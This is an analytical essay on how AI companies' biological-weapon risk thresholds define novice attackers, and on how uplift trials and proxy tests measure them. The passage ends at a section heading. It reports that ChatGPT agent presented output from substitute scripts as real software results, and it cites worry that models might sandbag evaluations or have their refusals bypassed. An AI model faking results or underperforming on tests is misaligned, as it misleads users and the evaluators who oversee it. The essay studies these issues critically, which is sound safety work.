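Which of the two is closer to making a weapon depends largely on how much tacit knowledge matters. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) uses the term both for hands-on skill, such as recognising by eye when a reaction has reached the right point, and for practical advice that experienced people pass on but leave out of written instructions. A model can probably supply more of the advice than the skill, since someone may have mentioned the advice in a paper or on a forum. Recognising the right point takes practice, although a model that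 can interpret photographs might help with that too.

The evidence on how much this matters is thin. In a 2024 pilot study, Anthropic had eight people do basic laboratory tasks, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. It took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people think, but acknowledged that the study was very small and the tasks fairly basic. Tasks that beginners can complete without a model also leave little room for one to improve their results.

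In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) also challenge the importance of tacit knowledge. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. This case shows that a determined person can sometimes overcome the barrier, but it doesn't show how many others would have failed. Skill in chemistry also may not carry over to work with living material. In February 2026, Anthropic still listed disagreement among experts about tacit knowledge as one reason it was uncertain about the risk from its models. Another was that it did not know how skilled the attackers would be.

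If tacit knowledge matters, the technician may well get more uplift than anyone else in the table. The technician already has practical skill and mainly lacks theory and planning, which a model can supply in writing. The computer scientist lacks both theory and practice, so good advice may not be enough. The virologist has both and needs the advice least. If this inference is right, a model could first become dangerous when used by someone quite unlike the graduate in Anthropic's example.

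### Time, money and equipment

A background describes a person at the start of a project, but they can learn along the way. The computer scientist might spend a year with a model as a tutor and end up with the skills of a good biology student. OpenAI includes "skill-building" in its description of the abilities it tracks in biology and chemistry, so this teaching presumably counts as assistance. The person would still count as a novice, because uplift is measured from their original background. But neither phrase specifies how long the learning may take.

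In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expected a serious project to take weeks to months, and expected non-experts to need "substantial and persistent guidance", asking dozens of questions over that time. It also considered people who get a good plan from a model in a short session and carry it out alone. It provisionally left them out of its main analysis, but said it could not be confident about how likely that threat was.

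Anthropic's 2026 risk report also gives some indication of how much money the actors have, describing them as "individuals or small groups with limited resources". A mechanical engineer with several million dollars doesn't fit that description but still fits the phrase in the policy. Money matters because the engineer could pay a technician or a biologist to do what the engineer cannot. It's then unclear whether the group still has a "basic" background. The most sensible reading is probably that the best-trained member determines the group's level, since otherwise a group of nine engineers and a virologist would count as novices.

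Both phrases cover people with different access to equipment. The technician works in a laboratory every day, whereas a biology graduate with an office job may have no access to one. In 2025, OpenAI called physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials a barrier, but not an absolute one. Anthropic argued that cheaper and more standardised equipment had lowered such barriers. Trial organisers normally give every participant the same laboratory and the same amount of time, so the results apply only to novices who could get similar conditions for themselves.

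### The gap between the tiers

The microbiology master's graduate with two further years of laboratory work is the hardest person to classify. This person has more than a "basic" background but isn't a world-class scientist. OpenAI used trainers with master's degrees and PhDs in biology to create and check its test data, which suggests that it regards such people as having real expertise, though it might not count them as experts at the Critical level.

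The tiers in OpenAI's companion document nearly form a scale of skill, but they mention only novices and experts. The next table compares how both companies' thresholds cover help given to people with more training. "By implication" means that the wording describes a different group, but a model that helped that group would presumably help this one too.

| Who gets the help | With a known threat | With a catastrophic novel threat |
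|---|---|---|
| A person with a basic background | CB-1 and High | CB-2 and Critical, by implication |
| The master's graduate, working alone | No clear threshold | CB-2 and Critical, by implication |
| A virologist with a PhD, working alone | No threshold | CB-2 by implication, and Critical |
| A well-resourced team with recent PhDs | No threshold | CB-2, and probably Critical |

The gap therefore concerns known threats. It may not matter much for the virologist, because a model gives little uplift to someone who can already do the work. It is more worrying for the master's graduate. Suppose a model raises such graduates' chance of completing a project from 20% to 50%, while novices stay close to zero. A gain of 30 percentage points is large on any reading of "significantly" or "meaningful", but neither company would have to conclude that the model had reached a threshold unless it counted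 these graduates in the lower tier.

Anthropic created a second gap, for novel weapons, when it changed CB-2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic has reported that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Significant uplift was enough under the earlier wording, so a model can now give a team of PhDs a good deal more help before it reaches CB-2.

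For the most part, these gaps in the two frameworks matter little in practice. General-purpose models that help a microbiologist will often help a novice too, and once a company applies safeguards, they cover users at every level of skill. But safeguards designed around beginners may work less well against people with more training. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections mainly against people who need sustained guidance, and it acknowledged that protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. The master's graduate probably needs to ask far fewer questions than the computer scientist, and so may be closer to that weaker case.

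For trained users, OpenAI relies partly on vetting. Infobae reports that organisations seeking access to GPT-Rosalind-6, which refuses fewer biology questions than OpenAI's main model, must show a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use and control over who gets access. Such organisations employ skilled microbiologists, so OpenAI's protection against misuse by these scientists depends less on withholding details than on the employer's controls and the model's refusal to help make biological weapons.

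### A typical member or the most able

People who agree on who belongs to the tier could still disagree about whether a model has to help a typical member or only the most able. OpenAI's "anyone with" and Anthropic's "individuals or groups" don't specify which. If one brilliant engineer can make a weapon with a model's help, the model has significantly helped an individual with a basic technical background, although it may be useless to nearly everyone else who has one.

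In a hypothetical example, 100 people with basic technical backgrounds attempt the same difficult project. Ninety are typical of that group, and ten are unusually able and persistent. An evaluator counts a model as reaching the threshold if it raises a person's chance of success by at least 10 percentage points.

| Members of the tier | Chance of success without the model | Chance with the model | Uplift |
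|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 90 ordinary members | 0% | 1% | 1 point |
| Each of the 10 most able members | 2% | 40% | 38 points |
| Average over all 100 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.7 points |

The model is far below the threshold if the threshold refers to a typical member of the group, and far above it if it refers to the most able. The average is also below the threshold, but it doesn't show how much the danger grows. If all 100 people tried, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.2 to 4.9. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, that increase matters much more than whether most of the 100 would still fail.

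Anthropic has used evidence that bears on both readings. In one trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Anthropic set a line at 2.8 times the score of the group without the model. That group scored 25%, so the group with the model needed 70% to reach the line. Comparing group scores seems closer to the typical-member reading, but a group can average 70% if everyone scores 70% or if half score 100% and half score 40%. Anthropic also reported whether any participant avoided critical failures, which is closer to a test of the most able. In a separate exercise, biosecurity specialists found errors in a model's advice that would stop "many actors" from succeeding, which leaves open the possibility that a few would notice and correct the errors.

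The word "groups" makes the tier's most able people matter more. If 10% of the tier is unusually able, a group of ten people chosen at random has about a 65% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.9¹⁰). That person could do the hardest work while the others helped, so a typical group might succeed with a model that would be little use to a typical individual. Real groups don't recruit at random, and may attract people more or less able than average.

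The most-able reading can also go too far. There is probably an engineering graduate somewhere who could teach themselves almost anything, and if that one person were enough to meet the threshold, the word "basic" would hardly limit the tier. The baseline removes part of this problem, because someone who would have succeeded anyway gets no uplift. A sensible compromise would be to consider a small but realistic share of the tier, such as the top tenth, though neither wording specifies a share.

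Measuring uplift for such a small share of people would be difficult. In a trial with 40 volunteers, half of them with the model, each half would include on average only two people from the top tenth. Even if the two with the model succeeded and the two without it failed, the difference could easily be luck.

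## Claude Opus 4: the first model treated as possibly able to help this tier

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, and switched on its ASL-3 protections for the first time. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make a weapon. Its policy at the time required the protections in that case, even without a finding that the model could give such help.

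Anthropic had been preparing for this since it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It judged that model far enough below the threshold, but saw some improvement on proxy tests for biological weapons and expected later models to come close. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to apply these protections to its next top model even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and wanted to start finding their faults early.

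The test results made the decision seem less like practice. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. But a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that ASL-2, the older and lighter set of protections, might still be enough. Anthropic said it would keep testing and might remove or adjust the new protections if it cleared the model. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside it, stayed at ASL-2.

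### The "cannot rule out" rule

In the system card for Opus 4, a document of test results published with the model, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A rule-out test can show that a model is below a threshold, because a model that does badly enough presumably lacks the ability. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. It sets a higher bar and usually requires a trial with people, which makes it slower and more expensive.

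A model can easily score between the thresholds for ruling it out and ruling it in. In one pair of automated virology tasks, a score below 50% would have ruled a model out, and a score above 80% would have counted toward ruling it in. With five attempts at each task, Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other.

The burden of proof matters most for a model in this middle zone. Anthropic's rule in 2025 required the company to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, so an unclear result meant stronger protections. If a developer had to act only once somebody had shown that a model was dangerous, the same result would change nothing. The argument for Anthropic's rule is that a lack of protections could contribute to a catastrophe, while unnecessary protections use some extra computing power and block some harmless questions from biologists. Even a modest chance that the model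 has the ability may then justify the protections.

The rule also removes an incentive to skip testing, since a company that had to act only on proof of danger could avoid acting by not looking for proof. A company that must prove safety could still gain from running the tests badly, because a model with poor instructions or too few tools will look weaker than it is. Anthropic tried to avoid this by giving the model search and research tools and, where possible, testing a version without safeguards.

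However, it is hard to prove that a capable model could not help anyone in a large group of people, and it gets harder as models improve. The rule may therefore put a model under ASL-3 protections even if that model would be little use to a real novice.

### The plan-writing trial

The most direct evidence about people came from the trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten people. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without safeguards. Participants could use any software but received no hints about which tools would help. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric covering the key steps.

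Anthropic hired the participants through two outside companies, SepalAI and Mercor. It calls them "novices" when discussing the results, but doesn't state their degrees or laboratory experience when describing the trial. For a separate written test, it had defined novices as people with STEM degrees, intermediates as those with degrees in the relevant field, and experts as those with PhDs in that field. If it used the same definition in the trial, the participants fit "basic technical backgrounds" well, although the group could have included anyone from a programmer to a physicist.

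| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only (control) | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 3.7 (earlier round) | Not given | 1.53 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered the risk acceptable at a ratio of 2.8 or less and significantly higher at a ratio of 5 or more. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided it was too close to 2.8 to rule out ASL-3.

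That was reasonable for such small groups. If ±13% describes the spread of individual scores and each group had nine people, the 95% range for the ratio would run from about 1.8 to about 3.6. If ±13% is instead a margin of error on each average, the range is wider. Both ranges include 2.8, so the trial could not show that the true ratio was below that line.

The 63% score is a grade for a written plan, not the probability of obtaining a weapon. Every participant had at least one critical failure, with or without the model, so if success means a plan with no critical failures, both groups scored zero and no ratio between them can be calculated. Anthropic later added that participants with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than the control group, which suggests that the models brought them closer to a workable plan.

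### What the ratio means when the baseline is low

A ratio depends as much on the score without the model as on the score with it. The next table shows the score a group with the model would need to reach each of Anthropic's two lines, for different baseline scores.

| Score without the model | Score needed for a ratio of 2.8 | Score needed for a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 10% | 28% | 50% |
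| 25% (the actual trial) | 70% | 125% |
| 40% | 112% | 200% |

With a very low baseline, a small gain produces a large ratio. A group that went from 2% to 10% would reach the upper line while still getting almost everything wrong. A high baseline limits how large the ratio can get. If the control group had scored 40%, perfect plans from everyone with the model would have given a ratio of only 2.5, which would be acceptable under Anthropic's lines.

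At the actual baseline of 25%, perfect plans would have given a ratio of 4. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a critique published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether the upper line really required a score of 125%. They said this might make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not given the range. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have crossed the upper line, though the trial could still have failed to clear one.

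Anthropic also expressed the upper line as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without a formula. Ho and Berg guessed at the following one:

raw uplift = (score with the model − score without it) ÷ score with the model

Under this formula, 0.8 is equivalent to a ratio of 5, and Opus 4 reached about 0.6. If raw uplift means the difference between the two scores, a group starting from 25% would need to score 105%, which is also impossible.

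The ratio was also sensitive to individual participants. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's ratio would have been about 2.9 and crossed the lower line. In a group of nine, one person scoring 27 points lower would have caused that drop in the average.

The trial scored plans against a rubric and did not measure their chances of success. If it had, a large ratio would matter even with a low baseline, because five times the chance means five times as many successful attacks from the same number of attempts. A plan whose rubric score improves from 25% to 63% might be much more likely to work, or it might be just as certain to fail at a later step. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

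### The other evidence in 2025

The remaining tests had mixed results. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte spent three days red-teaming the models, which means trying to get dangerous help from them. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process but still made critical errors. Anthropic also used the model as a stand-in for an "uplifted novice" in a test of 33 questions about biological weapons. The threshold was matching or beating experts on more than 80% of the questions. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic thought this test unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand.

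All of this concerned biology, although the threshold then covered every kind of CBRN weapon. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. Its new classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. The May 2025 decision therefore gives very little information about whether Opus 4 could have helped a chemistry graduate make a chemical weapon.

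### Epoch AI's critique

In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. Many of the tests were sets of questions with fixed answers. Models had quickly surpassed human experts on most of these, but it was unclear what that meant for a person trying to build a weapon.

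For most of the other tests, outsiders could not tell what the companies had measured. Anthropic did not publish the rubric for its plan-writing trial or explain where 2.8 and 5 came from. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed rubric might help an attacker, but Ho and Berg pointed out that publishing the range of possible scores would pose little danger. They also noted that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a danger creates extra work. They suggested that tests by outside bodies might deserve more trust.

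A more basic objection from sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons is that written tests leave out the physical work. A written plan cannot show whether its author has the manual skill to carry it out or could get into a suitable laboratory without attracting attention. Ho and Berg took this objection seriously but thought it possibly overstated, because virologists did not rate manual skill as clearly more important than other obstacles and many people already have access to laboratories. They expected that only physical trials could answer the objection, but warned that even these could mislead. A trial might overstate uplift if it used easy tasks or supplied equipment that an attacker would have to find, or understate it if volunteers had less time than a determined attacker would take.

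Yet they considered Anthropic "largely justified" in switching on ASL-3. This is consistent with their criticism. To stay at ASL-2, Anthropic would have had to show that Opus 4 couldn't help novices, and weak tests are as poor a basis for that claim as for the claim that it could. Their critique would have been much more damaging if Anthropic had announced that Opus 4 had definitely reached the threshold.

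Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that summer, but relied on written tests of the model.

### Anthropic's later account

In September 2025, Anthropic defended its concern about biological risk. It described the risk as low-probability but high-impact, and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about how large it was. It argued that a model, unlike a website, can sort reliable information from misleading information and help in real time when a person gets stuck. This is a reason to expect novices in particular to benefit, since experts are better able to judge information and solve problems on their own.

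Anthropic claimed less for the trial than its numerical thresholds had implied. It called text-based trials "imperfect proxies" and said that they demonstrated the "underlying plausibility" of a model helping a non-expert attacker more than the internet could. It also cited a similar experiment from 2023, in which models had made no statistically significant difference to people's plans, and attributed the new result to two years of progress in the models. That explanation is plausible, although different participants and a different rubric could explain part of the change. Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger study in a real laboratory to get firmer evidence.

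### How a precaution became the standard

Anthropic had said it might reverse the protections on Opus 4, but by February 2026 it was using Opus 4 as the reference point for later models. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), the company had since required ASL-3 protections for any model whose general capabilities were similar to or greater than those of Opus 4, which it judged with automated tests. It reserved the more expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, where the result could decide which protections a model needed.

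This uses a testing budget efficiently, but it made the strongest models the least likely to be tested with novices. Anthropic did not repeat the plan-writing trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, and reported the Opus 4 results instead. Those results showed only how much a model from nine months earlier had helped novices, not how much Opus 4.6 would. Anthropic acknowledged that it still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and every model after it.

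### The CB-1 findings of 2026

Anthropic stopped classifying models by rule-out and rule-in tests when it adopted version 3.0 of its policy. Its wording on the threshold for known weapons then became firmer during 2026.

| Date | Model | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "could not conclusively rule out" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "hard to be confident" |
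| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | "we treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | "we judge that the model has" CB-1 capabilities |

The first three wordings leave open whether the model can help a novice. "Treat" describes how Anthropic handles a model, and a company can treat a model as dangerous purely as a precaution. "Judge" describes what Anthropic believes about it.

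Only trained scientists took part in the human tests of Mythos Preview. More than a dozen specialists graded the model's help from 0 to 4, where 2 meant specific, actionable information that saved an expert meaningful time. The median grade was 2, which Anthropic counted as a meaningful signal of CB-1. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

A model can save an expert's time without enabling a graduate to do something new. Anthropic reasoned that a model must be able to give the kind of guidance a typical expert can give before it can reach CB-1. But a novice with that guidance might still lack the skill to follow it.

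Several of the specialists noticed that the model helped most where the user knew least, which would make it especially useful to novices. One cautioned that people may simply be worse at spotting errors outside their own field. The model also tended to elaborate on a flawed idea instead of challenging it. An experienced virologist may catch such a mistake, but a graduate in an unrelated subject probably would not.

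Anthropic also ran a trial on a known threat, in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would have made the procedure fail. The 12 participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, and nobody produced a complete protocol. People with basic technical backgrounds would probably have done no better than these PhDs on the same task, though an easier known weapon could give a different result.

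Anthropic had little practical reason to settle the matter. It said in the same system card that once the necessary protections are in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment of risk. By Mythos 5, Anthropic's attention had moved from graduates to teams of PhDs. It described the threshold for novel weapons as the difficult judgement, and said that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift "well-resourced threat actors".

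Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes CB-1 as the ability to "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". This definition is looser than the policy's, which requires significant help and includes deployment.

Anthropic cites no new trial with novices in that summary. The firmer wording may be correct, since Mythos 5.1 is much stronger than Opus 4 and guidance that is better for experts is often better for beginners too. But this is an inference from models' knowledge and experts' ratings of them, and it depends on how much of the remaining difficulty is in laboratory work.

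## ChatGPT agent to GPT-Rosalind-6: written tests in place of novices

Two months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI made a similar decision based on written tests and expert opinion. On 17 July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, which could search the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. It was the first OpenAI product with that rating, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI has since given the same rating to several stronger models, including GPT-Rosalind-6 in October 2026. Its published case for the rating still depends largely on tests the model takes alone.

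### What OpenAI knew about novices in July 2025

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) attributed the rating to gradual progress. The company's earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and the new one was a little better. OpenAI thought a series of improvements that each looked minor could take a model across the threshold without any single release standing out. It still had no definitive evidence about novices.

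The closest thing to evidence about novices came from seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity. Each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests, scored its work and judged how much it would help people with different levels of training. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical skill and critical judgement. The model also gave wrong details that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts thought the real threat was a resourceful novice who was willing to persist.

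None of the seven experts watched a novice use the model, so their answers are guesses, and experts may misjudge what beginners find hard. Still, the answers suggest that ChatGPT agent was closer to helping people just above the novice tier than to helping novices.

OpenAI's safeguards also went somewhat beyond the tier. The company planned them around two routes to harm. The first was helping novices "acquire or create and deploy" known biological threats, which is how the system card describes the High threshold, although the framework mentions only creating them. The second was helping experts create, modify and deploy known threats. No level in the framework covers that kind of help, but OpenAI said it had addressed the risk before the launch.

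SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, found that when the model could not run a piece of biological design software, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the software's real results. This fault would probably hurt novices more than experts, who are better able to notice it.

NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in its commentary *Risky Business* for choosing the High rating without definitive evidence of risk. OpenAI then gave gpt-5-thinking the same precautionary rating.

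### From a good answer to a successful novice

OpenAI's proxy tests cover troubleshooting, tacit knowledge and knowledge of biological risk. The table shows the main ones it used for ChatGPT agent.

| Test | What the model has to do | Human score | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Work out why a laboratory protocol failed and how to fix it (108 short-answer questions) | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the experts' consensus | Best of the models tested, but below both |
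| Virology troubleshooting | Solve laboratory problems from text and images (350 questions) | 40% on average | Above the average, but no better than earlier models |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Choose answers that people normally learn through experience or contacts | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
| Long-form biorisk questions | Write accurate answers on the five stages from idea to release | None given | Above 20% at every stage |

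For ProtocolQA, the comparison group was 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. OpenAI took published protocols, put a serious error into each and described the result the error would produce. The model had to explain what to change, as a supervisor normally would for a student.

But the question already contains a clear description of what went wrong. A novice has to notice the problem first, and may not know which details to report. They may also have made more than one mistake, and some may be slips of the hand they never noticed. Even with good advice, they still have to carry out the correction. The virology test with images is a little closer to real use, since a beginner can photograph something they can't describe.

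OpenAI made the test on tacit knowledge with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents. Some answers are hard to find without contacting the author of a paper or knowing people in the field, and others are known only to those who have tried the protocol. ChatGPT agent scored higher than about four in five of the PhD experts. However, a written test can cover the advice that experienced people pass on but not their manual skill. The questions are also multiple-choice, so the model picks from a list of possible answers, which a novice in a laboratory would not have.

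The long-form questions are the most direct test of sensitive knowledge, and the hardest to interpret. Gryphon helped write the questions and the detailed marking rubrics, and another OpenAI model graded the answers. Without a human score for comparison, readers can't tell whether a result just above 20% is good or poor. Even a high score would only show that the model has accurate information about the separate stages. A novice also has to recognise which questions to ask, put the answers in the right order and complete the whole project.

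Small choices in testing also affect the scores. OpenAI had earlier reported that its model o3, with web access, scored 43% on ProtocolQA, slightly above the median expert. After OpenAI removed more questions whose answers the model could have looked up, o3 fell below the median expert. That correction is fair if the test is meant to measure reasoning, but for a novice, how the model gets an answer matters less than whether the novice could have found it with the tools of 2021. SecureBio's virologists thought ChatGPT agent was better than earlier models at finding material in obscure publications, which is probably where a beginner's own searches would fail.

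OpenAI had acknowledged the weakness of this inference a month before the release, writing that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, and that the assessments could not definitively predict misuse. Outside researchers had similar doubts. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues said it was still unclear whether models that do well on biology benchmarks help novices more than the internet alone, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

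### The October 2024 critique and what has changed since

Some of these tests are revised versions of ones OpenAI used for o1-preview in September 2024. OpenAI rated that model Medium and said it could not meaningfully help novices, because making a weapon takes hands-on skills that models can't replace. In October 2024, a critic asked whether each of the three multiple-choice tests behind this claim was clearly easier than helping a novice, and whether o1-preview had clearly failed it.

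Both conditions are necessary. A model that fails an easy test presumably can't do the harder job of coaching a beginner, but failing a hard test proves little, just as a person who can't do calculus may still teach arithmetic well.

| Test in 2024 | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Did o1-preview clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, in multiple-choice form | Plausibly | No. It scored 81%, compared with about 79% for experts with a search engine |
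| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Hard to say without sample questions | Unclear. It scored 69%, but OpenAI gave no human score |
| Cloning Scenarios, on planning multi-step work with DNA | No, it may be harder | It scored 39%, compared with 60% for experts who had specialised software |

None of the three tests met both conditions, so they could not support the claim that o1-preview was below High. The critic claimed only that nobody could tell from these results whether the model was above or below High.

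The critic also pointed out that a model's score may be a poor guide to how well a person does with its help. In earlier work on long-form biology questions, novices had scored 20–30% with the internet alone and 50–70% with both the internet and GPT-4o. OpenAI later reported a score of about zero for GPT-4o alone on what seemed to be the same test. This comparison is weak because the questions or the grading may have changed in between. But a person with a model could outscore the model alone, because the person can break a problem into parts, ask again and throw out answers that make no sense.

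By July 2025, OpenAI had addressed several of these points. It had replaced the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA with short answers, which are harder to guess, and had tested its own group of experts. It had also published human scores for the tacit knowledge test and added the virology questions, SecureBio's outside assessment and the survey of experts. Cloning Scenarios was no longer among its listed tests.

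The new human scores also support the critic's suspicion about o1-preview. If the tacit knowledge questions were the same in both years, the model's 69% in 2024 was already higher than the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile. In that case, OpenAI had used a score better than most experts' as part of its evidence that the model couldn't help beginners.

The most important change was in the burden of proof. Unclear results had left o1-preview at the lower level but were enough to put ChatGPT agent at the higher one. This largely answers the critic's complaint, since OpenAI no longer had to show that ChatGPT agent failed anything. But a test can show that a model can help novices only if it is at least as hard as coaching a beginner through the real work, and OpenAI has not shown that any of its written tests are that hard.

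### GPT-Rosalind-6 and the 80% mark

By 2026, OpenAI was describing its test results more confidently. In June, it wrote that the biological and chemical evaluations of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life scientists, "met our threshold for High capability". This wording implies that test scores can meet the threshold, but the framework defines the threshold by what novices can do.

GPT-Rosalind-6 followed on 30 October 2026. Infobae, which reports the figures from OpenAI's system card, says GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training. The two differ in what they will answer and who may use them. GPT-Rosalind-6 passed OpenAI's indicative mark for the High level on three of four tests. These are presumably the four knowledge and troubleshooting tests that come first in the biology section of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026):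 ProtocolQA Open-Ended, TroubleshootingBench, biorisk knowledge and virology troubleshooting.

The mark for biorisk knowledge, another test made with Gryphon, is 80%. This equals the experts' consensus score on the 2025 test of tacit knowledge, although OpenAI may have chosen the number in some other way. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%, below the mark, based on its most common answer to each question over 32 attempts. Its score rose to 85.0% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct.

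OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer because the High threshold concerns ability, which safety training can hide. Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses 20. Its visible score is 70%, but it might know the answers to all 20 questions it refused. An attacker who got past the refusals could then have a model that scores up to 90%. OpenAI assumes this worst case, so its estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

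A comparison of the two models suggests this assumption is reasonable. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and answered 63.3% correctly, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. Since the models share the same weights, the 15-point difference between their scores probably comes almost entirely from the refusals. Astra must have been able to answer many of the questions it refused.

A model that refused every question would score 100% under this method, so an adjusted score above the mark may partly reflect refusals rather than knowledge. An adjusted score below the mark is still good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge in the test. GPT-Rosalind-6 reached the mark on this test only with the adjustment, but the adjustment probably didn't mislead by much, since the model refused few questions and scored within two points of the mark without it.

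A more direct method is to test a version that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) used such a version of OpenAI's next flagship model, released in November, and found mixed changes in its biological abilities, not a clear jump. OpenAI rated that model High as well. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi noted that the model's scores on the biological tests for High had fallen slightly, and worried that models might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Counting refusals as correct would not catch this, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like a lack of knowledge.

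Some of OpenAI's newer exploratory tests have little to do with novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that tests whether a model can predict the results of unpublished experiments, and another that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can complete by itself. These tests are more relevant to whether a model can help researchers or replace the human altogether, which are concerns closer to the Critical level.

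The 85.0% is GPT-Rosalind-6's score, not a novice's chance of success. OpenAI cautions that its tests measure specific abilities and do not fully assess a model's capacity to cause biological harm. In a simplified example, a project has ten steps, the model's advice on each is correct 85% of the time, and the novice follows every instruction perfectly. If one piece of bad advice ruins the project, the novice has about a 20% chance of finishing (0.85¹⁰). If the novice can recognise each failure and ask once more, with the same chance of a correct answer, the chance of finishing rises to about 80% (0.9775¹⁰). The model's test score is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how well novices notice failures, which OpenAI would have to measure by watching them work.

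## Trials that put novices in a laboratory

The most direct evidence on what novices can do with a large language model (LLM) comes from a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and let half use the leading LLMs. The group with LLMs was no more likely to complete the main tasks, but so few people in either group completed them that the LLMs could still have made a moderate difference.

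### How the trial worked

An independent statistician randomly assigned the volunteers to two groups. The 76 people in the first group could use search engines, online textbooks, YouTube and other ordinary websites, but no AI tools. The 77 people in the second group could use all of this plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. These models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 from the start, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last weeks. The first group's tools roughly matched OpenAI's baseline of 2021, although the internet of 2025 had four more years of papers and videos.

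The tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Participants also did a warm-up in measuring small volumes and a separate task in measuring RNA. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and could not ask other people for help. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

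The funders included the Frontier Model Forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio, so this appears to be the larger study that Anthropic said in 2025 it was co-sponsoring. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers helped design it. The researchers registered their main measure, completion of all three core tasks, before the work began, so they could not choose a more favorable one afterwards.

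### Four people against five

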